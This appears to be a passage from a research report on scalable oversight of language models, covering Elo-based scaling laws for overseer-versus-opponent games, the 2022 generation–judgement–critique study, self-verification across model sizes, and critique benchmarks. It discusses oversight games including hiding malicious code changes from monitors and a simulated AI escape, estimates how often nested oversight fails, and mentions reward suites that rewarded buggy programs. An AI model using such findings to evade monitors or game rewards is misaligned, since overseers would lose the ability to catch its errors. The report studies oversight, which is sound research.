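An average J can also hide problems on particular tasks. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested training with rewards from real test suites that passed some wrong programs. Wrong programs did not become more common overall, which is what the theory predicts for a positive J. But close to half of the reward the suites gave by mistake went to programs with real bugs, and these cases were concentrated on certain tasks.

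### How fast each side improves

In the example, oversight weakens because the difficulty of detecting errors grows faster than the verifier's ability. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) model this process with measurable rates, treating oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to get past it. Language models play both roles, and each model gets a separate rating for each role.

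The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which only the difference between two players matters. The overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400)).

Equal ratings give a 50% chance, and a deficit of 400 points gives about 9%.

Engels and colleagues then relate skill in each role to general capability, measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They propose that skill is flat while a model is too weak to really play, then rises in a straight line as capability increases, and flattens again when there is nothing left to gain, as with two perfect players of tic-tac-toe. They found this shape in a simple counting game.

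On the rising parts of the lines, the slopes decide how the contest develops. Let g be the overseer's general capability and Δ the opponent's lead. If the overseer's skill is b₁ + m₁g and the opponent's is b₂ + m₂(g + Δ), the overseer's advantage is

(b₁ − b₂) + (m₁ − m₂)g − m₂Δ.

The last term is the overseer's disadvantage from facing a more capable model, and it grows with the opponent's slope. The middle term determines how the overseer's chances change as both sides improve and the lead stays the same. Suppose the two sides would be evenly matched if both had the overseer's starting capability, but the opponent starts 400 points ahead. If the overseer's slope is 1 and the opponent's is 0.5, the overseer wins 24% of games at first and 50% once both models have gained 400 points. If the slopes are swapped, it wins 9% at first and 3% later.

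Engels and colleagues fitted such lines to four games: a party game about finding a hidden traitor, a debate before a judge, a contest to hide or find a malicious change in code, and a simulated escape by an AI system. The overseer's slope was steeper than the opponent's in every game except the code one. In that game, stronger opponents produced working changes more often but were no better at hiding them. Overseers caught working changes about equally often regardless of which opponent wrote them. The opponents' steep slope might therefore level off once nearly every attempt works.

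They also estimated how well oversight would work in stages. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next, until the chain reaches the target. Shorter steps are easier, but every step must succeed. Suppose overseer skill and opponent skill both rise one point for each point of general capability. Suppose also that the target leads the first overseer by 500 points in general capability, and that its opponent skill is 300 points above the first overseer's skill at overseeing. A single step succeeds 15% of the time. With two steps, each succeeds 43% of the time, and both succeed 18% of the time. With three, the chance that all succeed falls to 16%, so two steps are best.

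When the target is 400 points more capable than the first overseer and the number of steps is the best available, oversight succeeds an estimated 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in the party game, 10.0% in the code game and 9.4% in the simulated escape. These rates fall for stronger targets. The debate figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games.

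These estimates depend on strong assumptions. Engels and colleagues treat votes on a website as a measure of general capability, and they assume that skill keeps rising in a straight line. Multiplying the steps' success rates assumes the steps are independent, but a failure that one overseer misses could make the next failure more likely. The opponents were ordinary models following instructions to cheat, and models trained to evade oversight might do so more skillfully. The models they tested, all from early 2025 or before, spanned only 274 points of general capability, so any estimate for a 400-point lead extends at least one fitted line beyond the data.

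## The 2022 measurements on summaries and synthetic tasks

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI proposed measuring generation, judgement and critique on one scale, and tried it in 2022. Two of their results seem to conflict. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, but the CD gap, which measures how much better a model's judgements are than its critiques, did not shrink.

### Training one model for three jobs

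The main task was topic-based summarization, or summarizing what a text says about one subject, such as a story's setting. Paid labelers wrote more than 6,000 of these questions, with summaries, for about 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. They usually included a question on a subject the text did not cover, for which the right summary is empty.

The rest of the data was collected in rounds. Once a model had learned to imitate the labelers' summaries, the labelers wrote critiques of its summaries. Each critique covered a single flaw, which the labelers graded from minor to critical. The "yes" and "no" labels for training verdicts depended on whether a summary had drawn any critiques, and a summary with none counted as flawless. Labelers then marked whether critiques written by a model were valid and helpful. For this task alone, the final training set held about 31,000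 verdicts, 15,000 critiques and 42,000 judgements of critiques.

Saunders and colleagues trained five models of different capability on all of this together. The models learned only by imitating human examples, without reinforcement learning. The researchers ranked them by their loss on held-out labeler responses.

### Four tasks with an answer key

Only people could grade the summaries, so Saunders and colleagues added four synthetic tasks where a short program could check both answers and critiques.

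| Task | What the model has to answer | What a critique has to name |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | The sum of two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value |
| 3-SAT | True-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula | A clause of the formula that the values fail to satisfy |
| Alphabetizing | A list of 18 words in alphabetical order | A missing or extra word, or two neighboring words in the wrong order |
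| RACE | Two multiple-choice questions about a passage | The question with the wrong answer, and the right answer |

In the paper's addition example, the question is 505579 + 900050 and the answer given is 1505629. The critique reads "Digit at index 6 should be 4", counting from the right, which refers to the first 5 in the answer. A reader can check this from the hundred-thousands column alone, where 5 plus 9 makes 14. Nothing carries into that column, because both numbers have a zero in the column to its right. So the digit should be 4, and the correct sum is 1405629. A critique that named some other digit would count as invalid, even though the answer is wrong.

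Saunders and colleagues deliberately chose synthetic tasks on which critiques are easier to evaluate than answers, so success on them is not evidence that critiques are easier to evaluate in general. Training also differed from that on summaries. Each model first learned from 100,000 solved problems, then from verdicts and critiques on answers it had produced itself. Models of different sizes therefore learned from different mistakes, so a trend across sizes on these tasks combines the effects of model size and training data.

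### Larger models became better critics of themselves

To test self-critique, Saunders and colleagues had each model write a summary and then a critique of it, and labelers judged whether the critique was helpful. The larger models' summaries were harder to criticize. Labelers found nothing to criticize in more than 30% of the strongest models' summaries, compared with fewer than 15% of the weakest models'. The share of helpful critiques still rose with scale. It also rose when they counted only the summaries in which labelers had found a flaw themselves. This restriction matters because the models had to critique every summary, and no critique of a flawless summary can be valid.

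Saunders and colleagues also had models critique each other's summaries. Larger models' summaries were harder to critique, but larger critics wrote helpful critiques more often, and this improvement outweighed the added difficulty. The training data contained more critiques of the larger models' output, which may have biased the results, though the researchers thought the effect was minimal.

The critiques were modest. A former member of the OpenAI team, reviewing the work, looked at a random example about a cricket tournament. The summary names the three teams that took part, and the critique is that it doesn't name the winner. The reviewer thought this was fairly typical and could see how it would help a person, but found it unsatisfying because it was unclear how much detail a short summary should contain. In another random example, from the paper, a summary of a politician's views on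 human rights has "principals" instead of "principles". All five distinct critiques are about that word, and labelers marked three of them as helpful. So a rising share of helpful critiques doesn't necessarily mean that models find more of the serious flaws. Even the best model's critiques were helpful much less often than human ones.

On the synthetic tasks, larger models also generally wrote valid critiques of their wrong answers more often, but the improvement was less consistent. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to regard it as a fundamental trend, and they did not know whether it would persist after reinforcement learning on both the answers and the critiques.

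Only the large models could use their critiques to improve their own summaries. When a model revised its summary using the best of eight critiques, the revision beat the original in about 60% of comparisons, a result the former team member called suggestive but not decisive. The critiques may not explain the improvement, because a model that simply rewrote its summary eight times and kept the version it judged best seemed to do at least as well.

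### The gap between verdicts and critiques

Selecting answers by verdict or by critique beat picking at random except with models that could not do the task at all, so the GD and GC gaps were nearly always positive. On summaries, both gaps may have grown slightly with scale.

The CD gap was positive on summaries and 3-SAT, and negative on addition, RACE and alphabetizing. On summaries, it stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest. It may have fallen with scale on most of the synthetic tasks, but it rose on RACE. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the gaps depend on the task and that it was unclear whether the CD gap could be closed in general.

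They suspected that the negative gaps came from the answer key, which checks the critiques but not the verdicts. A short calculation shows how large this advantage can be. Take two answers to the same sum, one right and one wrong. The model has to criticize both, but any critique of the right answer is false, and the key throws it out. Suppose the model names a real error in the wrong answer with probability v. When it succeeds, selection by critique keeps the right answer, and when it fails, the two answers tie and a coin toss decides. The right answer then survives with probability

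v + (1 − v)/2 = (1 + v)/2.

If v is 60%, this comes to 80%, so a verifier would have to prefer the right answer in four out of five pairs to match a critic that misses two out of five errors.

The advantage is greatest where there are few critiques to try. A RACE answer covers two questions with four options each, so only six critiques are possible. Using critiques to select answers on RACE worked almost as well as using the answer key. That left critiques little room to improve, so a rise in the CD gap there would be good news, because it would mostly mean that verdicts were catching up.

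Critiques have less of an advantage on summaries. Most summaries have some flaw, so a person will often accept a critique of each and then have to decide which flaw is worse. People chose better summaries when they saw eight critiques of each instead of one, but apparently still not as good as those chosen by verdict. Choosing by critique worked better with four summaries than with two, but may have worked worse with eight than with four. The gain from having more summaries to choose from was no greater for larger models when the choice was made by critique, but seemed to grow slightly with model size when it was made by verdict.

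Another test did not rely on graders noticing flaws. Labelers had written pairs of summaries, one honest and one deliberately misleading, and the largest model had to identify the misleading one. It did better when it judged the summaries directly than when it wrote critiques and rated them itself. The critique method seemed to level off below direct judgment, however many critiques the model wrote. This suggests that careless grading does not explain the whole gap. But the model rated only whether a critique was helpful, so a fair complaint about spelling could count for as much as one that exposed the deception.

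OpenAI interpreted the gap as a sign that models know about some problems they "can't or don't articulate". The measurements do not show whether the models were unable to articulate these problems or just did not do so. They also do not rule out that the models reached correct verdicts using only a cue such as writing style.

### How both results can be true

Helpfulness scores compare a model's critiques with its own answers, while the CD gap compares them with its own verdicts. Larger models were better at answering, judging and critiquing. Their critiques improved more than their answers, so a helpful critique was available more often. Their verdicts improved about as much as their critiques, so the CD gap stayed the same.

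The two results also measure different things. A critique counts as helpful if it names any real flaw, but for selection it has to help separate a better answer from a worse one. For example, one summary of a trial might get the verdict backwards while another is accurate but misspells the judge's name. If the model criticizes a clumsy phrase in the first and the spelling in the second, both critiques may be valid and earn it a perfect helpfulness score, but they give a person relying on them no reason to prefer the accurate summary. A model could therefore become more helpful by finding more small flaws without its critiques becoming any more useful for choosing between answers.

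### How far the labels can be trusted

The study's data support the caveat that labelers miss flaws. Labelers found flaws in 54% of the best model's summaries when working alone, but in 78% when they could see the model's critiques. Labelers from the same pool provided the training labels for the verdicts and then graded the selected summaries, so the verifier may have learned to overlook the same flaws that the graders missed.

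Labelers also often disagreed. Two labelers comparing the same pair of summaries agreed about 75% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. If each labeler makes independent mistakes at the same rate, 75% agreement implies that each picks the better summary about 85% of the time. Random mistakes at that rate would shrink every measured advantage over 50% by roughly 30%, so a true win rate of 60% would look like 57%. This would make the CD gap harder to detect, but random mistakes could not create the gap.

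Agreement was no higher when labelers compared critiques, which gives no sign that critiques made judging easier here. This fits poorly with assisted oversight's assumption that people can judge a critique more reliably than the answer it concerns. It doesn't directly refute that assumption, because two people may agree that both critiques are valid and still disagree about which is more useful.

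The task was also easy. People needed at most about ten minutes to evaluate a summary, and the models were no better at summarizing than people were, so the study did not test the situation assisted oversight is meant for. The models were not trained with reinforcement learning, which might have pushed the generators toward flaws that a judge misses. It might equally have produced better critics, since a model that only imitates labelers is unlikely to write a critique that no labeler would have thought of.

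The error bars extend one standard error each way. Bars of that width miss the true value about a third of the time, so we should expect one or two misses among five models. The more usual 95% bars would be about twice as wide. "No trend" in the CD gap therefore means only that the data show no clear slope, and the gap could still be slowly narrowing or widening.

### Later attempts at the same measurement

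As of December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the three-way measurement on current models with human graders, though later studies have measured parts of it. Saunders and colleagues warned that their set-up would be hard to replicate because it needs large models, a lot of human data and several rounds of training.

McAleese and colleagues came closest in 2024, with much stronger models and human raters. Small verifiers were poor at detecting the inserted bugs and larger ones were steadily better, but verifier scores did not reliably predict how well critique models did. Because people had inserted the bugs, the experiment did not measure how good the models' own answers were. It also did not estimate the CD gap, which McAleese and colleagues left to future work.

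*ValueDCG* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to human values. Four openly available models had to decide whether a text expressed a given value, such as "power", and to explain the correct label. They had to explain why the text fits the label, how to change it to express the opposite, and how to rebut another reading. GPT-4o graded these explanations, and the researchers took the absolute difference between the grade and the accuracy of the verdicts. The researchers report that the two abilities do not improve together as models get larger. This is little evidence for or against the 2022 result. An absolute difference does not show which ability is ahead, and subtracting accuracy from a grade compares unlike units, a problem that best-of-N selection avoids. The models also saw the correct label before explaining it, so they did not have to detect anything.

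Two 2024 benchmarks cover other combinations of abilities. *CriticBench* compares generation and critique with correction, and *VISCO* scores both verdicts and explanations on reasoning about images. In VISCO, explanations improved especially strongly with model size, because smaller models may reach the right verdict without being able to give a coherent reason. That hints that the gap between verdicts and explanations closes with scale, whereas the gap on summaries stayed about the same. However, VISCO does not test how well models can use either ability to select answers.

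Newer models still detect errors that they do not mention. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers inserted mistakes into the models' written reasoning, and the models could give the correct final answer without mentioning the mistakes. This result does not show how much better the models' verdicts are than the critiques they would write if asked.

*Tampered ML* (2026) tests whether models can pick the sounder of two designs for a machine-learning experiment when one contains a planted flaw. Frontier models missed many of the flaws, and their choices changed with the order of the designs. The benchmark measures only judgement, so it doesn't show whether models make the same mistakes in experiments they design themselves, or whether they would judge their own designs as reliably as other people's.

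## Answering and checking across model sizes

The 2022 study compared five unreleased models from one company. The main comparison across sizes of openly available models comes from Song and colleagues, who tested Qwen, Llama and Yi models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used *base models*, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, because instruction training could have confused the comparison. The models gave only verdicts, so the results cover the gap between answering and judging, not the CD gap.

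### Three ways to get a verdict

The main test was GSM8K, with about 1,300 grade-school math problems. Each model generated 128 answers to each problem and judged each answer once. In *multiple-choice* verification, the score is the probability the model assigns to "Correct" rather than "Incorrect". In *chain-of-thought* verification, the model writes a justification of up to 50 words, then gives either a score from 1 to 10 or a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". Song and colleagues also used the tournament of paired comparisons described earlier.

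When Song and colleagues collected 64 verdicts on the same answer, the larger Qwen-1.5 models usually gave the same verdict, so asking for more than one verdict per answer in the same way would have added little.

Results depended heavily on the verification method. Keeping the answers with the highest multiple-choice scores raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter (7B) Qwen-1.5 model by about 7 points but lowered the 14B model's by 2 to 6 points. Chain-of-thought verification was more consistent and helped every medium-sized or large model, though it was lenient, with 10 out of 10 the most common score. It raised the 7B model's accuracy by only 1.8 points, whereas keeping just the answers that passed the multiple-choice check and both chain-of-thought checks raised it by 9.1. A small gap under one method is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot judge its answers.

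### How much of the rise is better checking

The table gives results for Qwen-1.5, using chain-of-thought scores and only answers that scored at least 8. The last column is this report's own calculation, explained below.

| Parameters | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Relative gap | Relative gap if skill stayed at the 4B level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 11.3% | −0.01 | −0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1.8B | 32.8% | 0.95 | 3.1% | 4.5% |
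| 4B | 50.2% | 2.14 | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| 7B | 53.2% | 1.84 | 5.5% | 7.3% |
| 14B | 63.9% | 1.69 | 8.0% | 8.8% |
| 32B | 70.3% | 1.84 | 8.4% | 9.7% |
| 72B | 74.6% | 2.47 | 15.0% | 10.3% |

From 4B upward, the gap stays near 2 points while accuracy climbs from 50% to 75%. The relative gap more than doubles, because the same 2 points are a larger share of the remaining errors. Song and colleagues describe this rise as steady, although their figures include a dip at 7B. They conjecture that the relative gap grows linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

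Some of the rise would happen even if checking skill never changed. In the two-answer calculation above, the relative gap is p(2a − 1), where p is the generator's accuracy and a is the verifier's skill at picking the right answer. If a is constant, the average relative gap is proportional to average accuracy, however much the questions vary in difficulty. This is also roughly true of the lenient filters here, which passed wrong answers almost as often as right ones. The last column therefore scales the 4B model's relative gap in proportion to accuracy.

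If skill had stayed constant between 4B and 32B, the rise would have been larger than the one observed. Only the 72B model does clearly better than constant skill predicts, and constant skill still accounts for about two fifths of its advantage over the 4B model. In terms of a, the 4B model's result corresponds to picking the right answer about 57% of the time and the 72B model's to about 60%, both close to the 50% expected from chance.

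The results differ in other model families. In Qwen-2, the relative gap rose from 10.0% at 1.5B to 14.3% at 72B, less than the 16.7% expected if skill had stayed constant. In Llama-2, it rose from 1.8% at 13B to 12.2% at 70B, three times the expected figure. Checking therefore improved most clearly in models that started out very poor at it.

"Constant skill" may understate how much larger models improve at judging, because it refers to each model's success on its own answers. If a larger model's mistakes are subtler, its verdicts must improve just to keep *a* at the same level. This comparison can't separate the two changes, because each step up in size replaces both the generator and the verifier. When Song and colleagues varied one at a time, stronger verifiers widened the gap and stronger generators narrowed it, so a flat gap probably reflects two trends that offset each other.

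### Trivia and sudoku

On Natural Questions, a set of trivia questions, accuracy rose from 6.5% for the smallest Qwen-2 model to 41.5% for the largest, but the gap stayed below 1 point at every size. It also stayed below 1 point in the other model families, and was sometimes negative. Song and colleagues expected this, because judging an answer to a trivia question requires the same knowledge as answering it. A model that has never learned who won an election can't check a proposed winner either.

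For trivia, they reported only multiple-choice verdicts, the method that had given erratic results on mathematics. But Lu and colleagues, whose verifiers reasoned in writing, also found smaller gains on knowledge questions than on mathematics and logic puzzles.

Sudoku should show the opposite pattern, because a finished grid is much easier to check than to produce. Song and colleagues tested models on 288 four-by-four puzzles. Filtering Qwen-2 72B's answers by its own verdicts raised its accuracy from 8.8% to about 26%. Llama-3.1 70B went from 1.7% to about 7%, and Qwen-1.5 72B gained just over a point. Llama-2 70B, Llama-3 70B and most smaller models gained nothing.

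The smaller models solved so few puzzles that the verifier seldom had a right answer to keep, but this doesn't explain their failure. If all puzzles are equally hard, Qwen-2 72B must have passed wrong grids only about 28% as often as right ones. A verifier that good would have added about 5 points to the 7B model's accuracy of 2.1%, but the 7B model's own verdicts added nothing. Checking a sudoku is easy in the sense of complexity theory, but a particular model may still be unable to do it. Song and colleagues suggest that models see plenty of checked mathematics during training but little checked sudoku.

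### Larger models did not improve themselves for longer

In the self-training experiment described earlier, two or three rounds used up the gap at every model size, although a larger model might be expected to get more rounds of improvement out of its own verdicts. On MATH, a harder set of problems, it took about four rounds. With multiple-choice verdicts, one round was enough for the 7B model.

Part of the improvement came from learning to put the final answer in the form the grading program expected, not from better judgement. This made the 7B and 14B models more accurate after the first round than the filtered answers they had learned from. Someone who measured only accuracy before and after training would have credited this gain to self-checking.

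Song and colleagues also investigated why the trained 7B model lost some of its rare right answers. The loss disappeared when they filtered answers with an answer key, but it remained when they used Qwen-1.5 72B, because training reinforced the wrong answers that this stronger verifier accepted.

### Newer models and models trained to follow instructions

The trend in the relative gap may not hold for models trained to follow instructions, which are the kind people use. When Song and colleagues tested such models, the trend disappeared for Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2.5. It remained for Llama-2, though they had only three sizes of that model.

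Lu and colleagues tested 21 such models, with up to 72 billion parameters. Larger models judged answers correctly more often, but the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families, the strongest in the study, gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. The older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families gained more. Lu and colleagues suspect that the stronger models had already checked their work while answering. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from the older families.

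If so, the small gap is good news, because the models already use their judgement when they answer. But such phrases do not prove that a check caught an error. Lu and colleagues also found that training Qwen models to reason made them accept more of their own wrong answers, which fits the less favorable reading of a small gap.

Qwen3 models can benefit from checking their own solutions when they check more extensively. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) had each model write up to eight solutions to a competition problem. The model then ran three kinds of check on each solution, five times each, and the solution had to pass every time. In the first check, the model guessed the question from the solution and compared its guess with the real question. In the second, it looked for factual or logical errors, and in the third, for a wrong answer.

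| Model | Accuracy on AIME 2026 | Gain from checking | Accuracy on HMMT 2025 | Gain from checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 9.7% | +1.0 | 6.7% | +2.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.3% | +8.7 | 39.3% | +6.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.0% | +5.7 | 42.3% | +4.7 |

The gain rises and then falls, but the 4B and 8B models are almost equally good at these problems, so the fall is poor evidence about what happens as models become more capable. Training the models on solutions that passed the checks also gave mixed results, with the 4B model gaining most in mathematics and science and the 8B model in programming.

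A model may be able to improve on a single answer without judging its answers, by sampling several and keeping the most common one. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared this majority vote with the model's own pick, using identical sets of eight answers from Qwen2.5 models. At 1.5B, the vote was right more often by 8.0 points on one mathematics benchmark and 11.3 on another. At 7B, it led by only 2.0 and 1.3 points, too little to distinguish from chance with 150 questions per benchmark. The gap could narrow without any improvement in judgement, because a stronger model's answers agree with each other more often, and a verifier that always picks the majority answer will match the vote.

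The smallest models can fail completely at checking their own answers. In another of Mirzaei's tests, the 1.5B model had to mark its answer correct or incorrect after each attempt, and it marked every one correct. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that a 1B Gemma model often turned right solutions to "knights and knaves" puzzles into wrong ones when revising them. In these puzzles, some people always lie and the solver must work out who. A 4B model taught itself to do better on puzzles with two or three people, but could not progress to puzzles with six or more without an answer key.

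Above that threshold, a model's size is a poor predictor of how well it checks its own answers. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found better self-checking in a 7B Qwen model than in a 1.5B one, but an 8B DeepSeek model was not as reliable. Across the models tested, self-checking had no simple relation to parameter count.

These 2026 comparisons all used models smaller than the largest that Song and colleagues tested, and the leading commercial models are far more capable than any model in either group. Repeating the GSM8K measurement on the commercial models would reveal little, because they make hardly any mistakes on grade-school problems for a verifier to catch.

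### When there is no answer key

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) compares models of different sizes trained to write short stories using only their own judgement. A model writes eight stories for the same prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model compares them in pairs. Stories that win more comparisons earn more reward. At first, the only criterion is whether the story fits the prompt. The researchers add another, such as plot or dialogue, every hundred training steps until there are thirteen.

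Motwani and colleagues then compared each trained model's stories with those of the same model before training. The trained version won 54.6% of the time at 0.6B and 75.2% at 14B. They take this as a sign that the method will work increasingly well on the largest models. The evidence for that is weak, because the 4B model had already reached 73.9% in their main experiment, which leaves hardly any rise between 4B and 14B. A Llama model with only 3 billion parameters reached 76.4%. They also adjusted the training settings for the larger models and had the 14B model write twelve stories per prompt instead of eight.

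GPT-5.2, a stronger model, judged which stories were better. Three professional annotators broadly agreed with it about the 4B model, preferring the trained version's stories 70.5% of the time, but humans did not repeat this check across model sizes.

Motwani and colleagues also measured the gap before any training, by letting models pick the best of several of their own stories. The 8B model gained more from this than the 4B model, however many stories they had to choose from. This need not mean that the 8B model was a better judge. As the researchers show, the gain from choosing between two stories is

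gap = μν,

where μ is the average difference in quality between two of the model's stories, and ν is how far the judge's ranking beats chance, counting large differences in quality more heavily. A model whose stories vary more in quality has a larger gap even if its judgement is no better.

Models can also get better at judging answers without getting better at producing them. Zhao, Cao and Ling (2026), in *Where Research Ideation Begins*, tested whether models could identify a limitation of a scientific paper that later researchers went on to address. From 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, models became much better at picking that limitation from a list, but not consistently better at proposing it. Training could improve proposals without a larger model. An 8B model trained on thousands of limitations that later papers had addressed scored 0.452 out of 1 for recovering such limitations, against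 0.262 for the best model without this training.

The scoring gives a proposed criticism no credit if nobody happened to pursue it, even if the criticism is sound. The test of judgement is also easier than the task of a model checking its own work, because somebody has already found the important limitation and put it on the list. A model choosing among its own proposals can pick that limitation only if it proposed it.

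## Critique benchmarks: finding, explaining and reporting flaws

The comparisons across model sizes relied mostly on verdicts, which an answer key can grade automatically. Critiques are harder to grade because someone has to know what is wrong with the answer. Critique benchmarks provide that information for a fixed set of test items, so that many models can be compared. They measure whether models find flaws and can say what the flaws are. A few recent ones also measure whether models mention flaws without being asked.

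### How a critique benchmark works

A critique benchmark needs questions, a mixture of sound and flawed answers, and a key that marks which answers are flawed. In the more informative benchmarks, the key also describes the flaws. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) collected mistakes that models had made on their own when answering medical questions, had a model write flawed solutions to mathematics problems, and had experts write flawed answers to graduate-level science questions. They acknowledge that planted flaws are somewhat artificial and may differ from those of a model trying to deceive.

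Researchers score critiques by the verdict alone, by whether they match the flaw listed in the answer key, or by whether they lead to a better answer. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that shows the difference. Razors come four to a pack and cost $4 a pack, with a buy-one-get-one-free offer, and the buyer has a $2 coupon. The task is to find the cost of each razor if she takes two packs. Google's PaLM-2 model counted the price of both packs, subtracted the coupon and divided $6 by eight razors to get 75 cents. The same model then criticized this answer, noting that the second pack is free, so each razor costs $2 / 8, or 25 cents.

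Verdict-only scoring gives credit for the word "incorrect" and ignores the rest, so a critic that wrongly objected to the use of the coupon would score just as well. Luo and colleagues used it anyway because earlier work had found that correct conclusions usually come from correct reasoning.

Matching requires the critique to mention the free pack. A person or another model decides whether the critique and the key describe the same flaw, and can get this wrong. A critic that finds a real flaw missing from the key gets no credit. *CRITICEVAL* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a graded version of this method. GPT-4 scored each critique from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a human-checked reference critique, whose score was set at 8. Its scores agreed closely with human judgments, but much less so without the reference.

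Scoring by revision means having a model use the critique to correct the answer, then checking whether the result is 25 cents. This comes closest to measuring whether a critique is useful. But a strong model may solve the problem from scratch without using the critique, and a weak one may fail even with a good critique.

### The first benchmarks

Luo and colleagues took questions from school mathematics, short programming exercises and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. From 780,000 answers by PaLM-2 models, they kept about 3,000, favoring convincing mistakes on questions of medium difficulty. For mathematics, they chose the wrong answer that the model gave most often. Among the models trained only to predict text, only the largest PaLM-2 did clearly better than chance at judging the mathematics and TruthfulQA answers, and it was right about programs only 54%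 of the time. Because the researchers picked mistakes likely to fool a model, these figures probably understate how well the models would catch ordinary mistakes.

Luo and colleagues also had PaLM-2 models of five sizes judge their own answers. For each question, they sampled one right and one wrong answer from each model. This makes the test a cleaner measure of judgment than the relative gap, because a larger model could not score better merely by being right more often. Larger models were better at judging their own answers on mathematics, but models of every size performed at about chance on TruthfulQA. Luo and colleagues suggest that a model can catch an arithmetic mistake when it rechecks its answer but not a false belief, which fits Song and colleagues' results on trivia.

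*CriticBench* (not Luo and colleagues' benchmark of the same name) had 17 models answer questions, judge an existing answer to each, and try to correct that answer. Larger models were more consistent across the three tasks and less often failed at all of them. But every model had some questions where it succeeded only at judging, though lucky guesses about the verdict inflate their number. Models also sometimes answered a question correctly and corrected the existing answer, but misjudged whether the existing answer was right.

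Being good at a task did not make a model good at judging answers to it. On tasks such as counting objects and repeating phrases according to rules, GPT-4 answered 95% of the questions correctly, but its verdicts on other answers had an F1 score of only 64 out of 100. F1 combines the share of rejected answers that are wrong with the share of wrong answers that the model rejects. A model that rejected every answer would score 51 on these tasks.

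The overall results also look worse under the same check. About 52% of the answers in the benchmark are wrong, so rejecting everything would earn an F1 score of 68. When the models saw worked examples first, GPT-4 scored 86, and none of the other 14 general-purpose models reached 68. The prompt also mattered a great deal. Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter model, rejected 22% of the answers when asked only for a verdict, but less than 5% when asked for an analysis as well.

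Revision made the answers worse for most models. A model that changed nothing would have scored 48.4%, the share of original answers that were right. Only GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Mixtral did better, and all but GPT-4 did so by three points or less. When GPT-3.5 revised only the wrong answers, the total rose to 61.2%, still below the 62.7% it achieved by answering every question from scratch. A wrong answer can evidently mislead the model revising it, so a poor revision score may be weak evidence of a poor critique.

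### Verdicts and named flaws in newer models

FindTheFlaws scores verdicts and named flaws separately, as do some benchmarks of mathematical proofs. Recchia and colleagues tested eight models, the newest from spring 2025. A Claude model judged whether each critique matched the flaw the experts described. The table shows the best result on each set of questions, which may come from a different model in each column. The comparison figures come from human experts where available. Otherwise, they show how often OpenAI's o3 identified the flaw when it could see a correct solution next to the flawed one.

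| Subject | Best verdict score (F1) | Flaws named by the best model | Comparison for naming flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.94 | 80% | 34% (one clinician) |
| Graduate-level science | 0.80 | 69% | 79% (o3 with correct solution) |
| Mathematics | 0.87 | 87% | 91% (o3 with correct solution) |
| Arguments about programs | 0.97 | 77% | 60% (human experts) |
| Lojban, a constructed language | 0.90 | 87% | 87% (one expert) |

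The models ranked differently depending on whether they were scored on their verdicts or on the flaws they named. On graduate-level science, GPT-4o's verdicts were about as good as those of Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, but it named fewer of the flaws. A developer who compared only verdicts would have seen little difference between the three models.

Guessing can produce a difference between the two scores, so the difference is not necessarily knowledge that a model cannot put into words. If a model finds the flaws in 60% of flawed answers and tosses a coin over the rest, it will reject 80% of the flawed answers, even if it knows nothing about the flaws it failed to name. The best-of-N comparison of verdicts and critiques avoids part of this problem, because random verdicts do not help to pick the better answer.

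Scores based on this matching also have a ceiling below 100%. Even with a correct solution for comparison, o3 and the experts disagreed about the first error in more than a fifth of the science solutions. The clinician's 34% may partly reflect such disagreement, since the key came from other clinicians. The scores therefore don't establish that the best model is more than twice as good as a doctor at finding medical errors. For programs, a benchmark can avoid much of this ambiguity by requiring the critic to supply an input that makes the program fail.

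The hardest items were arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reason. The best model found the flaw in 40% of them, and human experts in 26%. The experts often disagreed with each other, so some items may be ambiguous. Still, Recchia and colleagues found that both people and models often missed faulty reasoning when its conclusion was right. This is a weakness in any scheme where a person reads a model's critique, because a correct verdict may make a bad explanation seem sound.

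### Size matters less than the family

In CriticEval, larger models wrote better critiques than smaller ones of the same family. The average score rose from 4.1 to 5.6 between the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter Qwen models, and from 3.4 to 4.1 between the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 models. But the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 scored 5.2, more than a point above the largest Llama-2. GPT-4 Turbo scored 7.8, close to the human-checked references. A GPT-4 model had drafted those references and also did the grading, which probably raised GPT-4 Turbo's score. Better answers were harder to critique, as in the 2022 study.

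*AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 11 models could find wrong steps in reasoning about sound recordings. Size was again an unreliable guide to performance. Larger Gemma models did better than smaller ones, but a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model beat its 7-billion-parameter counterpart. Models that were better at finding wrong steps were not always correspondingly better at choosing among answers, a problem the 2022 study of summaries also raised.

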